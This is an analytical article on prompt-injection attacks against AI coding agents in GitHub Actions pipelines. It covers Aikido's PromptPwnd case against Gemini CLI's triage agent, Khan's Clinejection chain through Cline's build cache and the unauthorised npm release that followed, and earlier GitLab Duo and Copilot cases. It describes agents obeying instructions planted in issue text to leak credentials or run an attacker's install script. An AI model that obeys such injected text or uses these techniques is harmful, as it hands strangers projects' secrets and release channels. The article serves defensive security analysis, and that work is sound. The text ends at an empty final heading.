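# Prompt-injection demonstrations against AI agents in CI/CD pipelines

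## How AI agents run inside build pipelines and how outside text reaches them

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever something changes in the project. For most of their history, these pipelines ran fixed scripts. Many now also run AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as a command shell, a file editor or the code-hosting site's API. Projects use these agents to sort bug reports, review proposed changes and write fixes.

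That work requires the agent to read text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in material that a model reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. Since late 2025, security researchers have published a series of these attacks in which agents leaked credentials, exposed private code or opened a path to a project's releases. A pipeline is a valuable target with or without AI because it often holds the keys for publishing the software. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), who ran such attacks in working pipelines for their study *GitInject*, point out that compromising an open-source project affects everyone who uses what the project publishes.

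### One run on GitHub Actions

Researchers ran most of the demonstrations on GitHub Actions, the CI/CD service of the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub stores each project's files and their history in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone with an account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) and open a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Outsiders lack write access, so they can't change the repository directly. They make the change in their own copy, called a fork, and ask the maintainers to merge it.

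A run begins with an event. Maintainers choose which events start a run by placing workflow files in the repository. Each workflow lists the automated steps, the events that start them and the permissions they carry. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that adds labels whenever someone creates a new issue. When a user does so, GitHub finds the matching workflow and starts its jobs, each on its own runner. A runner is normally a virtual machine that GitHub supplies for that job and then discards, though organisations can host their own. The runner works through the job's steps in order. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a step either executes commands or uses a reusable component, which GitHub calls an action. Any step can also draw on a record of the event, which contains the issue's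 title and body just as the user typed them.

Most steps need some permissions. GitHub gives each run a temporary credential called GITHUB_TOKEN that lets its steps act on the repository, and maintainers can limit the token's permissions to, for instance, reading code and labelling issues. Maintainers can also store secrets, which are credentials such as an API key for a model provider or a token for publishing packages. Each run produces a result, such as a test verdict, a comment, a label or a new release, and a log, which outsiders can also read if the repository is public.

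### Which events an outsider can cause

Outsiders can open issues, comment on them and post in discussions. If the maintainers have set a workflow to run on one of these events, an outsider can start it. The workflow then runs with access to secrets, according to *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, a survey by the cloud-security company Wiz. Pull requests from forks are more complicated because GitHub offers two triggers for them.

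In GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* the difference comes down to whose version of the workflow file runs. Under the pull_request trigger, the runner uses the file as it would stand after the merge, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow in the very change they propose. GitHub therefore withholds secrets from these runs, limits GITHUB_TOKEN to reading, and can hold a run until a maintainer approves it. Under pull_request_target, the runner takes the workflow file from the project's own default branch. Outsiders cannot alter that file, and GitHub accordingly supplies the secrets and a token that can write. (Wiz also lists comments on pull-request reviews among the events that expose secrets, whereas GitHub's guide puts them under the same restrictions as pull_request. GitHub runs the service, so its guide is the safer authority.)

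The restrictions on pull_request apply to pull requests from forks. RunsOn, a company that sells runners for GitHub Actions, notes that a pull request from a branch of the same repository normally gets the usual secrets, because its author already has write access. An administrator of a private repository can also allow secrets to be sent to workflow runs from forks.

The pull_request_target trigger was a security risk well before pipelines included language models. Maintainers who want to test an outsider's code in a workflow with access to secrets have the workflow fetch and run that code, which exposes the secrets to whoever wrote it. GitHub calls this a "pwn request". In June, GitHub (2026) changed its standard checkout action, which copies code onto the runner, to refuse a fork's code under this trigger unless the maintainers opt out. GitHub then announced in *pull_request_target blocked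 by default December 2* (2026) that public repositories would block the trigger from that date unless a policy allows it. Neither change covers workflows that start from an issue or a comment.

GitHub's guide tells maintainers to ensure that a workflow only inspects a fork's code as data and never executes it. This distinction is fairly easy to make with a compiler or a test suite, but harder with an agent, because text the agent only inspects can change what it does next.

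### The agents and their usual work

Anthropic's Claude Code Action, OpenAI's Codex Action and Google's Gemini CLI Action each run the developer's coding agent on a runner. GitHub's simpler AI Inference action sends a prompt to a model and returns text that later steps can use. GitHub also offers Copilot's coding agent, which takes on a programming task and submits the result as a pull request. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026), since October 2025 this agent has scanned the code it writes for vulnerabilities and exposed credentials, attempted repairs, and reported them in the pull request's summary. These checks do not test the text the agent receives.

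Wang and colleagues list the agents' usual jobs as issue triage (reading, labelling and answering new issues), pull-request review, code changes, test debugging and help with releases. To gauge how common these agents have become, Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub code in September 2026 for workflow files that refer to the actions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The table shows their counts alongside the default checks and powers in Wiz's survey.

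| Action | Workflow files, September 2026 | Who can start it by default | Default powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | about 30,300 | accounts with write access | writes files, runs Git commands, pushes changes to the repository |
| Codex Action | about 2,200 | accounts with write access | writes files in its workspace, uses a shell inside a sandbox, limited pushing |
| Gemini CLI Action | about 1,600 | no built-in check | writes files, uses a limited shell, pushes changes, opens pull requests |
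| AI Inference | no count | no built-in check | returns text; can open pull requests only if maintainers connect further tools |

Nearly nine in ten of the files refer to Anthropic's action. The count of 30,300 includes workflows that a stranger cannot attack, because Claude Code Action and Codex Action by default reject anyone without write access. Some maintainers relax that check. Gemini CLI Action and AI Inference leave the check to whoever writes the workflow, as do most such components. Wang and colleagues examined 1,033 candidate AI actions and found an explicit check on the caller's identity in 21 of them, or about 3% after excluding the 301 that turned out not to use a language model.

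### Prompt injection and script injection

Build pipelines were vulnerable to injection before they ran AI agents. GitHub's *Script injections* warns that fields such as an issue's title or body can contain strings that the runner interprets as code. For example, a workflow might print the title of each new issue by pasting it into a shell command. The shell receives the maintainers' command and the outsider's title as a single line, so it executes any shell syntax in the title. According to GitHub's documentation for its code scanner, an attacker can then steal any secret in the workflow, as well as GITHUB_TOKEN.

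A reliable fix, recommended by GitHub (2023), is to store the title in an environment variable, a named value that programs on the runner can look up, and have the script read it from there. The shell then treats the title as a value rather than as code, so the script just prints whatever characters an attacker typed.

The same precaution gives an agent very little protection. The environment variable keeps the shell from executing the title, but the title still enters the model's prompt word for word. The shell's grammar prevents a quoted value from becoming a command, and a model has no equivalent rule. It processes both the maintainers' instructions and the outsider's text as language, so an ordinary English sentence can act as an instruction. According to Wang and colleagues, script injection requires control over an interpreter's syntax, while an attack on an agent requires only influence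 over meaning.

The defences also differ in reliability. A script that reads its input from a variable in the recommended way is always safe against this flaw, but a model is not certain to refuse a stranger's instruction. Wiz calls the available defences against prompt injection probabilistic and advises maintainers to assume that an attacker who controls the input will eventually succeed. Filters help somewhat. Claude Code Action, for example, strips hidden comments and invisible characters from GitHub text before the model reads it, which makes it harder to hide instructions from human readers but does not remove instructions written in visible text.

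An issue-labelling workflow from OpenAI's Codex repository, which Wang and colleagues present in simplified form, is a harmless example of how outside text reaches an agent. When someone opens an issue, a first job builds a prompt from the issue's title and body and the maintainers' request to choose suitable labels. The agent answers with a list of labels, and a second job, an ordinary script, attaches them to the issue.

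Suppose a user reports a spelling mistake in the manual and adds that such reports belong under the label for urgent security problems. The maintainers wanted the model to treat the body as information about the issue, but it may take the remark as guidance on how to label and return the security label, which the script then attaches. The shell ran no foreign code and the agent had permission to choose that label, so no component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Maintainers could sensibly make the script reject any label outside an approved list, but this would not prevent the error because the security label is on the list. The only harm is a misfiled report, which a maintainer can quickly correct.

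In this case the outsider's text took effect through the agent's answer, because a later script used that answer without checking it. Wang and colleagues call this route prompt-to-script. If the agent has tools, the text can take effect earlier, through a command the agent runs or a file it edits, which they call prompt-to-agent. The distinction matters for defence because removing an agent's shell access blocks much of the prompt-to-agent route but would not stop the attack in the labelling example.

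### What an attack needs

An attacker can go from causing a wrong label to stealing a credential only if several conditions are met at once. An outsider must be able to trigger the agent, and the outsider's text must reach it. The agent must hold credentials or powers worth misusing and have some way to send data out or change something.

The trigger is the condition that maintainers control most directly. They can restrict the agent to people with write access, or require a maintainer to approve each run. GitHub (2026) has also introduced rules that let an organisation decide which users, roles and apps may start workflows, and on which events. But Isbarov and colleagues observe that withholding approval prevents the attack at the expense of denying the contributor the automated service, while granting it restores the whole exposure. A maintainer who approves a run without spotting the injected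 instruction starts the agent for the attacker.

Outside text can reach the agent through an issue's title and body, comments, and the code under review. It can also arrive in an agent configuration file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads as instructions from the project's owner. An outsider can sometimes supply such a file in a pull request.

The agent may inherit whatever credentials the job has, which can be more than the maintainers remember. Wiz points to steps that log in to a cloud service and leave a credential file on the runner's disk. This file doesn't appear in the repository's list of secrets, and in Wiz's tests the models handled it less carefully than an ordinary secret.

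An agent can leak secrets through a public comment or the workflow's log, so the attacker doesn't need a network connection from the pipeline to their own machine. In one of Wiz's tests, the Gemini agent declined to publish the contents of a cloud credential file in a new issue, but then printed them in the workflow's log.

These conditions overlap with what the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Isbarov and colleagues also use the phrase. The trifecta describes data theft, which is slightly too narrow for pipelines, because an agent that can approve a pull request or alter a release can do serious harm without sending any data out. An attack fails if any one condition is missing, but removing a condition also makes the agent less useful. For example, a triage agent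 that outsiders cannot reach cannot triage their issues.

### Four grades of evidence

Claims that such attacks work rest on evidence of very different strength. The weakest evidence comes from reading code. A researcher or a program traces an issue's text through a workflow and finds that it reaches the prompt of an agent with dangerous powers. Wang and colleagues built an analyser that does this across thousands of workflows. This method can show that a path exists, but only running the workflow can show whether a given model would follow the attacker's text.

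Researchers can also demonstrate an attack in a private copy by setting up a repository with the same workflow, attacking it, and observing what the agent does. Isbarov and colleagues work this way, with a fresh repository for every test. The model and runner are real, but the researcher chooses the settings, which can greatly affect the result. For the Gemini workflow, Isbarov and colleagues replaced the pull_request trigger with pull_request_target so that the workflow would have access to secrets when it ran on a pull request from a fork. A project that kept the original trigger would not be exposed to the same theft.

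In a demonstration on a live service, the researcher attacks a repository or product that its owner actually operates, with the settings and credentials the owner gave it, so there is no doubt that the setup is realistic. However, a responsible researcher stops before publishing a malicious release, so the success of this final and most damaging step is often inferred from the access obtained.

An attack by a third party is the strongest evidence that the danger is practical, because someone other than a researcher or the owner chose the method and got a result. Such attacks tend to be the worst documented. An owner may be able to show that an intruder used a stolen publishing token but not prove that the intruder got it by prompt injection.

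## The issue-triage agent in Google's Gemini CLI repository (PromptPwnd, December 2025)

On 4 December 2025 the security company Aikido published an attack in which a bug report caused an AI agent to post its credentials publicly. Rein Daelman's *PromptPwnd* uses its title as the name for a general pattern, in which a workflow inserts an outsider's text into the prompt of an agent that has both credentials and tools that can leak or misuse them. His worked example came from the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent.

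### From a bug report to a published key

The Gemini CLI project uses its own agent to sort incoming issues. Issue triage was one of three ready-made workflows in *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, Google's announcement of Gemini CLI Action. According to Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes*, a guide for contributors, the triage workflow runs as soon as someone opens an issue. An attacker needed only a GitHub account, not a maintainer's approval.

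The workflow stored the issue's title and body in environment variables, then inserted both into the prompt with a request to review them. Using environment variables this way guards against script injection but not against prompt injection.

The agent had three credentials: an API key for Gemini, an access token for Google Cloud, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could read and write issues and pull requests. The workflow's settings listed only four shell commands as its tools: one that prints text and three that view, comment on and edit issues.

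Daelman's test issue began with an ordinary complaint about a login button, followed by a passage that posed as an extra instruction from the project's agent configuration file. The passage told the agent to write its Gemini API key and GITHUB_TOKEN into the issue. The model followed it and ran the edit command, which put both credentials in the issue body, where anyone could have read them if the repository had been public. Daelman says the same approach could have leaked the Google Cloud token too.

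A thief would have had to use the GITHUB_TOKEN quickly, because it stops working when the workflow run ends, and Daelman describes its write access as covering issues and pull requests. An API key normally works until its owner revokes it. Daelman compares the danger with Shai-Hulud 2.0, a worm that had spread through software packages the week before by stealing secrets. Its operators began by stealing credentials from two projects, AsyncAPI and PostHog, through a flaw in a GitHub Actions workflow. The comparison is fair as a general warning about pipeline credentials, but Daelman did not show a route from the leaked Gemini credentials to the project's releases.

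### Why a short list of permitted commands did not help

Google's list limited the agent to four harmless-looking commands but did not restrict what the agent could put in them. The choice of commands was understandable, since a triage agent has to look at issues and label them.

Every command the attack used was on the list of permitted commands, so even perfect enforcement of the list would not have stopped the attack. The edit command is the clearest example. A script in the OpenAI labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues describe uses the same GitHub command to attach labels, but with different arguments the command can rewrite an issue's title or body. A maintainer who permits it for labelling therefore also permits the agent to replace the whole report with text of its choosing. The commands ran in an environment that contained the credentials, so that text could include them.

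Removing the edit command from the list would not have been enough, because the agent could still have posted the credentials in a comment. Even the print command could have exposed them in the public log, as happened in Wiz's test of a Gemini agent.

A better design would remove the agent's publishing tools. The agent would return the name of a label, and an ordinary script would check it against an approved list before attaching it to the issue. An outsider could then cause at most a wrong label.

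Google's advisory of April 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), disclosed a separate fault in the lists. Earlier versions of Gemini CLI ignored such fine-grained lists when running in a mode that approves every tool call automatically, so an agent with permission only to print text could run any command. Daelman's attack did not need this fault.

### The test conditions and Google's fix

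Aikido's Daelman worked on a private fork with no link to Google's live repository, used test credentials, and accessed no valid Google token. Under the grades of evidence set out earlier, this is a demonstration in a private copy, although Daelman wrote in the passage's heading that Aikido hacked Gemini CLI.

Daelman's result on the copy probably applies to the original, because Google's workflow file was public, he could reproduce its prompt and tool list, and anyone could start the live workflow by opening an issue. It is unclear how reliably the attack would have worked. Daelman describes one success, gives no count of failed attempts, and does not name the version of the Gemini model. One success proves that the leak was possible, but a maintainer cannot tell from it whether an attacker would have needed one issue or fifty, and fifty strange issues would probably have attracted attention.

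Aikido reported the flaw through Google's OSS Vulnerability Rewards Program, a bug bounty program for Google's open-source projects. According to Aikido, Google fixed the flaw within four days of the report. Press accounts such as The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* repeat this figure and attribute it to Aikido.

Daelman does not explain what Google changed. By April 2026 the triage workflow no longer passed GITHUB_TOKEN to the agent because, according to a comment in the file, the step ran on untrusted input. But Lisichkin (2026), in *My Agentic Trust Issues*, found that another step had left a copy of the token on the runner's disk, where the agent could read it.

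The four days also cover only Google's own repository. Other projects had the same pattern in their workflow files, and their maintainers had to find and change it themselves.

### Claude Code Action, Codex Action and AI Inference

Daelman argues that the fault comes from a way of building workflows that is not specific to Gemini. However, he has less evidence for the other vendors' products, and it concerns what happens after a maintainer has turned off a protection.

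One setting in Claude Code Action turns off the default check for write access, so anyone can trigger the workflow. Daelman calls the setting "extremely dangerous" and reports that in Aikido's tests, an outsider who could start such a workflow could "almost always" obtain a privileged GITHUB_TOKEN. He does not say how many tests this is based on. The Cline project, which develops a coding assistant, used the setting in a workflow that later became the subject of a much more serious case.

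The attack in that finding worked even when the workflow did not put the outsider's text into the prompt, because Claude could fetch the issue with its own tools and read the same words. Keeping the title and body out of the prompt therefore gains a maintainer little if the agent's first task is to look up the issue. A scanner that only searches for issue fields inside prompts would also miss this attack.

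Codex Action has the same default check, plus a safety setting that by default removes administrator rights on the runner. Daelman says that a workflow is vulnerable only if its maintainers have weakened both. This seems right for credential theft but not for every attack. In Wang and colleagues' simplified version of OpenAI's labelling workflow, OpenAI has opened the action to every user, so an outsider can influence the labels through the agent's answer, whatever rights the agent has on the runner.

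GitHub's AI Inference normally just returns text, but it has an option that connects the model to GitHub's MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to give models access to outside tools, and GitHub's server offers functions such as reading repositories and opening pull requests. If a maintainer enables the option, an outsider who successfully injects a prompt can use those functions with the workflow's privileged token. Daelman names this risk but does not work through an attack.

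Press coverage made these findings sound broader than they were. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you* reported a new vulnerability in most major commercial AI coding apps, and described the settings for Claude and Codex as simple commands that can override the defaults. Those settings are lines in the project's own workflow file, so the maintainers, not an attacker, would have to override the defaults. Gemini CLI Action was vulnerable even without such a mistake, because it has no built-in check on who starts it.

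### Was it the first demonstration?

The summary at the top of Daelman's post for Aikido calls the work the "first confirmed real-world demonstration" that prompt injection can compromise CI/CD pipelines. Further down, he calls it "one of the first verified instances". eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* quoted the stronger claim near the top.

Researchers had shown earlier in 2025 that text on a code-hosting site could make an AI system leak private code. On 22 May, Legit Security's *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft* described an attack on GitLab Duo, the chat assistant of GitHub's competitor GitLab. The researchers hid instructions in a source file in a public project. When a user asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, it followed the instructions, read code from a private project that the user could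 see, and added to its answer an image link containing that code. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the researchers' server. Legit Security had reported the flaw in February, and GitLab fixed it before publication.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) appeared four days later and resembles the Gemini case more closely. The researchers placed a malicious issue in a public demonstration repository. A user then asked Claude, running in Anthropic's desktop application and connected to GitHub's MCP server, to look through the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, collected personal information from the user's private repositories, and published it in a pull request on the public repository. As in Daelman's attack, the instruction came from an issue, the agent's credentials gave it more access than the task required, and the stolen data leaked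 through GitHub itself.

Both of these attacks targeted systems that worked in a conversation with a user, not in a pipeline, and used that user's access. Neither attack could start until the user asked something. By default, Claude Desktop also requires the user to confirm each tool call, though Invariant Labs points out that many users choose to approve them all in advance. In the Gemini repository, opening the issue triggered the attack.

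Work on GitHub's Copilot coding agent is harder to distinguish from PromptPwnd. In August, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) showed that an outsider's issue could lead Copilot to insert a backdoor into a pull request. The firm targeted its own demonstration project, and a maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot and later accept its change. The backdoor compromises the software itself, which is arguably worse than a leaked key, but the attack works only if the maintainer overlooks it.

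The most serious rival is an attack that did reach pipeline secrets. *Copilot or Coconspirator*, by adnanthekhan, reports that an issue could lead Copilot to add a workflow file to a branch of the project's own repository. GitHub required a maintainer to approve any run that Copilot started, but this rule did not cover runs that somebody else started. The attacker could open a pull request against Copilot's branch, trigger the workflow, and obtain the repository's secrets and a GITHUB_TOKEN with full write access. A maintainer had to assign the issue to Copilot first, which is normal use of the product. The attacker could add the malicious text just after the assignment, so even a careful maintainer would not have seen it beforehand.

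adnanthekhan reported this to GitHub on 21 May 2025, more than six months before Aikido's post. GitHub closed the triggering route within two days, fixed the editing trick in July and paid a bounty. His post has no date but mentions a change of 8 December, so he seems to have published it after Aikido. His was the earlier finding, and Aikido's the earlier publication.

Aikido's claim holds only in a narrow form. Among these cases, PromptPwnd appears to be the first published demonstration against an agent that ran inside a real project's pipeline and started without any action by a maintainer. The broader claim, that nobody had previously confirmed prompt injection could compromise a pipeline, conflicts with adnanthekhan's report to GitHub. "Real-world" also needs qualifying, since the workflow was real but the attack took place in a private copy. Daelman's more modest wording is preferable.

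### The five unnamed companies

Aikido also says that the flaw affects at least five Fortune 500 companies and probably many more. Daelman says Aikido hasn't named them because it was still working with companies on fixes, and he promises details once they have patched. Withholding the names of companies with open vulnerabilities is normal and responsible, but it means outsiders can't check the number.

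The meaning of "affected" is also unclear. Daelman writes that only some of the workflows had confirmed exploit paths and that some of the attacks required a collaborator's permissions, but he does not say which of the five companies these limits apply to. A company could count as affected because an outsider could steal its cloud credentials, or because one of its workflows contains a risky pattern that only its own staff can reach. Daelman says attackers had begun to target AI agents in pipelines, but he describes no such attack, and nothing in the post indicates that a criminal had attacked any of the five.

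Aikido has a commercial interest in reporting a large number of companies, because it sells a scanner for this kind of flaw. The first option it offers worried readers is to run that scanner, which has a free version. This is no reason to think the figure is false, and Google accepted and fixed the one case that Aikido described in full, which counts in the firm's favour. But the figure is best treated as an unverified vendor claim until Aikido names the companies or someone else repeats the count.

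### Aikido's detection rules and advice

Aikido's second option, which does not require its product, is a set of rules it published for Opengrep, an open-source program that searches code for specified patterns. Aikido invited other security vendors to use the rules, and maintainers can run them on their workflow files in a browser. The rules only examine code, so after a match, maintainers still have to check who can start the workflow and which credentials the agent holds.

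Daelman also makes four recommendations. One is to limit the agent's tools, and in particular to avoid letting it write to issues or pull requests. This would have stopped the leak as he demonstrated it, but maintainers would need another way to attach labels, such as the separate script described above.

His second recommendation is to keep untrusted text out of prompts or, where that is impossible, to sanitise and validate it thoroughly. A triage agent can never keep such text out, because its job is to read strangers' reports, and sanitising cannot reliably remove an instruction written in plain English. Keeping the text out of the prompt is also not always enough. In Aikido's own tests on Claude Code Action, the agent found the text without any help from the prompt.

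Daelman also recommends treating the agent's output as untrusted code and never executing it without validation. This helps in workflows where a later script uses the model's answer, but it would not have helped Google, whose agent ran the damaging command itself. Finally, he recommends limiting the network addresses from which a leaked GitHub token can be used. That could make a stolen token useless to an attacker on another machine, but it would not protect the Gemini API key, which is a Google credential.

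The obvious omission is advice to keep credentials away from the agent. The model's shell commands don't need access to a cloud token to label an issue. Removing that access takes more work than deleting a line from the settings, as the copy of GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner's disk later showed, but it would leave an attacker with far less to steal after a successful injection.

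## How an issue title could reach Cline's release credentials (Clinejection, February 2026)

Keeping credentials away from an agent does not help much if the agent can tamper with another job that has them. The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had kept their publishing tokens out of the workflow that ran their issue-triage agent. On 9 February, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) described how an outsider could still use an issue title to obtain those tokens. Its author, Adnan Khan, had reported the Copilot flaw to GitHub the previous May. Eight days after his post, someone used one of the tokens to publish an unauthorised version of Cline.

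Cline's extension for Visual Studio Code had recently passed five million installs. Many copies update automatically, so anyone who can publish a new version can run code on many developers' machines.

### From an issue title to a shell

Cline's maintainers added the triage workflow on 21 December 2025, seventeen days after Aikido published PromptPwnd. The workflow ran Claude Code Action on every new issue. The maintainers had turned off the action's default check for write access, so anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent. The project's safety therefore depended on what the agent could do.

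The workflow put the issue's title straight into the prompt. A title is short, but Khan needed only enough room to claim that the agent had to install a software package before it could continue.

Google had limited its triage agent to four commands, but Cline's agent had a general shell and could run any command. It also had tools for editing files and browsing the web. Installing a package is routine in software work, and a package can run its own script during installation. Claude therefore only had to agree to the installation, and the attacker's script then ran without the model reading it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the package could appear to come from Cline itself, because GitHub makes changes in a stranger's fork reachable through the original project's address.

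In Cline's *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) accepts that giving a model in a pipeline both a shell and untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell.

The immediate damage would have been modest. The triage job held an Anthropic API key, which an attacker could have stolen and used to run up charges, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could read the code and write to issues but could not change the repository. A maintainer who reviewed only this workflow file might reasonably have thought the risk tolerable, because the serious danger came from something that was not in the file.

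### How a build cache joined two separate jobs

A build cache stores files from one pipeline run for reuse in later runs. Software such as Cline depends on many third-party libraries, and downloading them for every build is slow. A workflow can instead save the folder of libraries under a label, called a key, and later runs can restore the folder using the same key.

Cline's nightly release workflow used a cache in this way. At about 2 a.m. UTC, it built a preview version of Cline from the latest code and published it. The workflow calculated the cache key from a file that lists the exact version of every library. A matching key therefore showed that the list had not changed, but not who had saved the folder or whether its files were genuine. Those files can contain code that runs during the build, so anyone who controls them can control the build.

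Maintainers give each workflow separate permissions and secrets, but workflows can still share a cache. As Khan explains, all workflows that run on a project's default branch use the same cache, and any of them can read from it or write to it, even if its workflow file never mentions caching. A workflow triggered by a new issue runs on the default branch, so Cline's triage job, which strangers could control, could leave files for the nightly job, which held the publishing tokens. Neither job needed permission to start the other or to see its secrets.

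The triage workflow had little to do with caching. According to Khan and Rizwan, the two workflows shared a cache simply because they belonged to the same repository and ran on the same branch, so choosing different keys would not have separated them. Willison (2026), in a short summary of the case, wrote instead that both workflows stored their libraries under the same key, which would make the fault look like a careless choice of name.

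GitHub does not let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, and the triage job lacked permission to delete one. Khan's post describes a way around these limits. He says a GitHub policy change in November 2025 had made this method much faster.

### Nightly tokens that could publish production releases

An attacker could not have reached the workflow for Cline's regular releases by the same route, because that workflow did not use the cache. However, the nightly workflow's tokens could also publish regular releases.

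Cline distributed its software through four registries. The registry for its JetBrains plugin used separate credentials, which the flaw did not expose. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace and Open VSX, an alternative to it, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension, and Cline published its nightly and regular extensions under one identity. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to a single package. But Cline released the nightly and regular versions of its command-line tool as the same package, so a token limited to that package could still publish both.

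Cline later told Khan that regular releases had needed a maintainer's approval, which it said had helped reduce the exposure. That approval seems unlikely to have stopped someone with a stolen token, because it was a step in Cline's own release process, and anyone with a valid token can publish directly to the registry without it.

Khan recommended removing the agent's shell and editing tools, not using caches in workflows that hold publishing tokens, and publishing nightly versions under a separate identity with its own credentials. The cache change looks the most worthwhile because it adds only a few minutes of build time and works however the model behaves. Restricting the agent's tools is also worth doing, though Google's agent leaked its credentials with only four commands available.

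### What Khan ran and what he inferred

Khan tested only the start of this chain. He copied Cline's repository, changed the workflow slightly to get fuller logs, supplied his own Anthropic API key and filed issues in the copy. He reports that Claude Opus 4.5 ran his installation script in every attempt.

Khan does not say how many attempts he made. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), an investigation Michael Bargury carried out with an AI forensic tool, lists nine of the test issues, which came in three successive forms. Khan may have been refining his text or just trying different things, and neither he nor Bargury says whether any early form failed. Even so, a capable model that complied every time is a worse result for Cline than the single success Aikido reported against Gemini.

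Khan inferred the rest from Cline's workflow files, which were public, and from the registries' rules on tokens. He did not alter Cline's cache, take a token or publish anything. By the grades set out earlier, the first step was a demonstration in a private copy and the remaining steps rested on reading code. (The copy was private in the sense that Khan controlled it. Anyone could look at it, which turned out to matter.)

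Khan had good grounds for the inference. He had written Cacheract, an open-source program that demonstrates attacks through GitHub's build caches, and he says he had used the same technique successfully in several other disclosures. In Cline's post-mortem, Rizwan accepts every step of the chain. But the title of Khan's post contains the phrase "compromising Cline's production releases", which a reader could easily take to mean that he had done so.

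### Unanswered reports and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. A week later, after another researcher had raised the matter with the Cline team on Discord, Khan wrote to one of Cline's developers. On 18 January he sent a message to the chief executive. He received no reply to any of these messages. He sent a last email on 7 February, received a ticket number, and disclosed the flaw publicly two days later.

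Rizwan says that within 30 minutes Cline had then removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials. It also stopped its release workflows from using the cache that same day.

When Cline's staff replaced the credentials, they deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They then checked a page that lists tokens for the whole organisation and saw no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed token. Trying to use the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

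On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and Open VSX, and he passed the warning on to Cline. The next day Cline replied that it had revoked every publishing token and that an audit of all releases since 21 December had found no unauthorised ones. The audit result was correct, but Cline had not revoked every npm token.

It is less clear whether the sender was telling the truth about Open VSX. Rizwan says Cline had replaced the Open VSX token on 9 February, but Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, reports a second round of replacements on 11 February. Cline found no unauthorised release on Open VSX.

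### The unauthorised release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI, the command-line version of the assistant. Cline found that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical to the previous release. The intruder had changed the version number and added a script that ran during installation and installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent that runs on a user's machine and can be given wide access to it.

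New users got the altered version, 2.3.0, by default for about eight hours, until Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. Cline marked 2.3.0 as deprecated seven minutes later, but deprecation only attaches a warning. Plate (2026) found that npm still offered 2.3.0 the next day, in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, an analysis for the security company Endor Labs. The attack did not affect the extensions for Visual Studio Code and the JetBrains editors.

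Outsiders could have spotted the release, version 2.3.0, almost at once. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitoring system run by Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged it after 14 minutes. Cline's earlier releases had come from GitHub Actions through trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from a known workflow and attaches a signed record of the package's origin. Version 2.3.0 came from an ordinary account and had no such record.

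Plate infers from the package's metadata that Cline had set up trusted publishing but had not disabled the older method, which lets anyone with a long-lived token publish. npm recommends restricting token-based publishing once trusted publishing is in place. If Plate is right, that restriction would have made the stolen token useless, even after Cline deleted the wrong token. Since the incident, Cline has published to npm only through trusted publishing.

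### How many people it reached

The usual figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from Likhith. Cline gives no number in its post-mortem or its security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), so StepSecurity is the only source for the figure. It is plausible, because Plate puts downloads of all versions of the package at 418,545 for the thirty days up to the incident, or roughly 4,650 in an average eight hours.

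Nearly all the downloads in that monthly total were of legitimate versions, so the total does not measure the attack's reach, though it is sometimes cited as if it did. The five million installs are of the editor extension, which the attacker did not tamper with.

The number of people affected was probably below 4,000, because npm's download counts include build servers, mirrors and security scanners, but LWN (2026), a Linux news site, reported 4,000 installations. Some installations certainly occurred. According to The Hacker News (2026), Microsoft's threat-intelligence team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which it attributed to the altered package.

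### How much harm it did

Plate considers the overall impact low. OpenClaw is not malware, and the script installed its files without setting up or starting the background service that would have kept it running. He thinks the attack has "more the character of a prank" and says victims do not need to replace their passwords and keys.

Likhith is more worried, arguing that OpenClaw gives an attacker lasting access because it runs permanently in the background and can reach the user's files, credentials and shell. This would be alarming if the altered package had started the service, but Likhith does not show that it did, and Plate says it did not. Likhith also cites a severe vulnerability in OpenClaw, but it affected only versions older than 2026.1.29, and the script fetched the latest version. Plate's assessment is better supported, although Snyk still advises users to replace exposed credentials.

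Cline's advisory also rates the incident as low severity, while OSV's record, *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), lists the package under malicious code. Bargury questions the low rating and considers the breach as severe as any. The rating is reasonable for what happened to people who installed version 2.3.0, but it doesn't reflect how badly Cline's defences had failed. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) points out that the same installation script could have delivered a program that stole credentials.

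### What is known about the theft of the token

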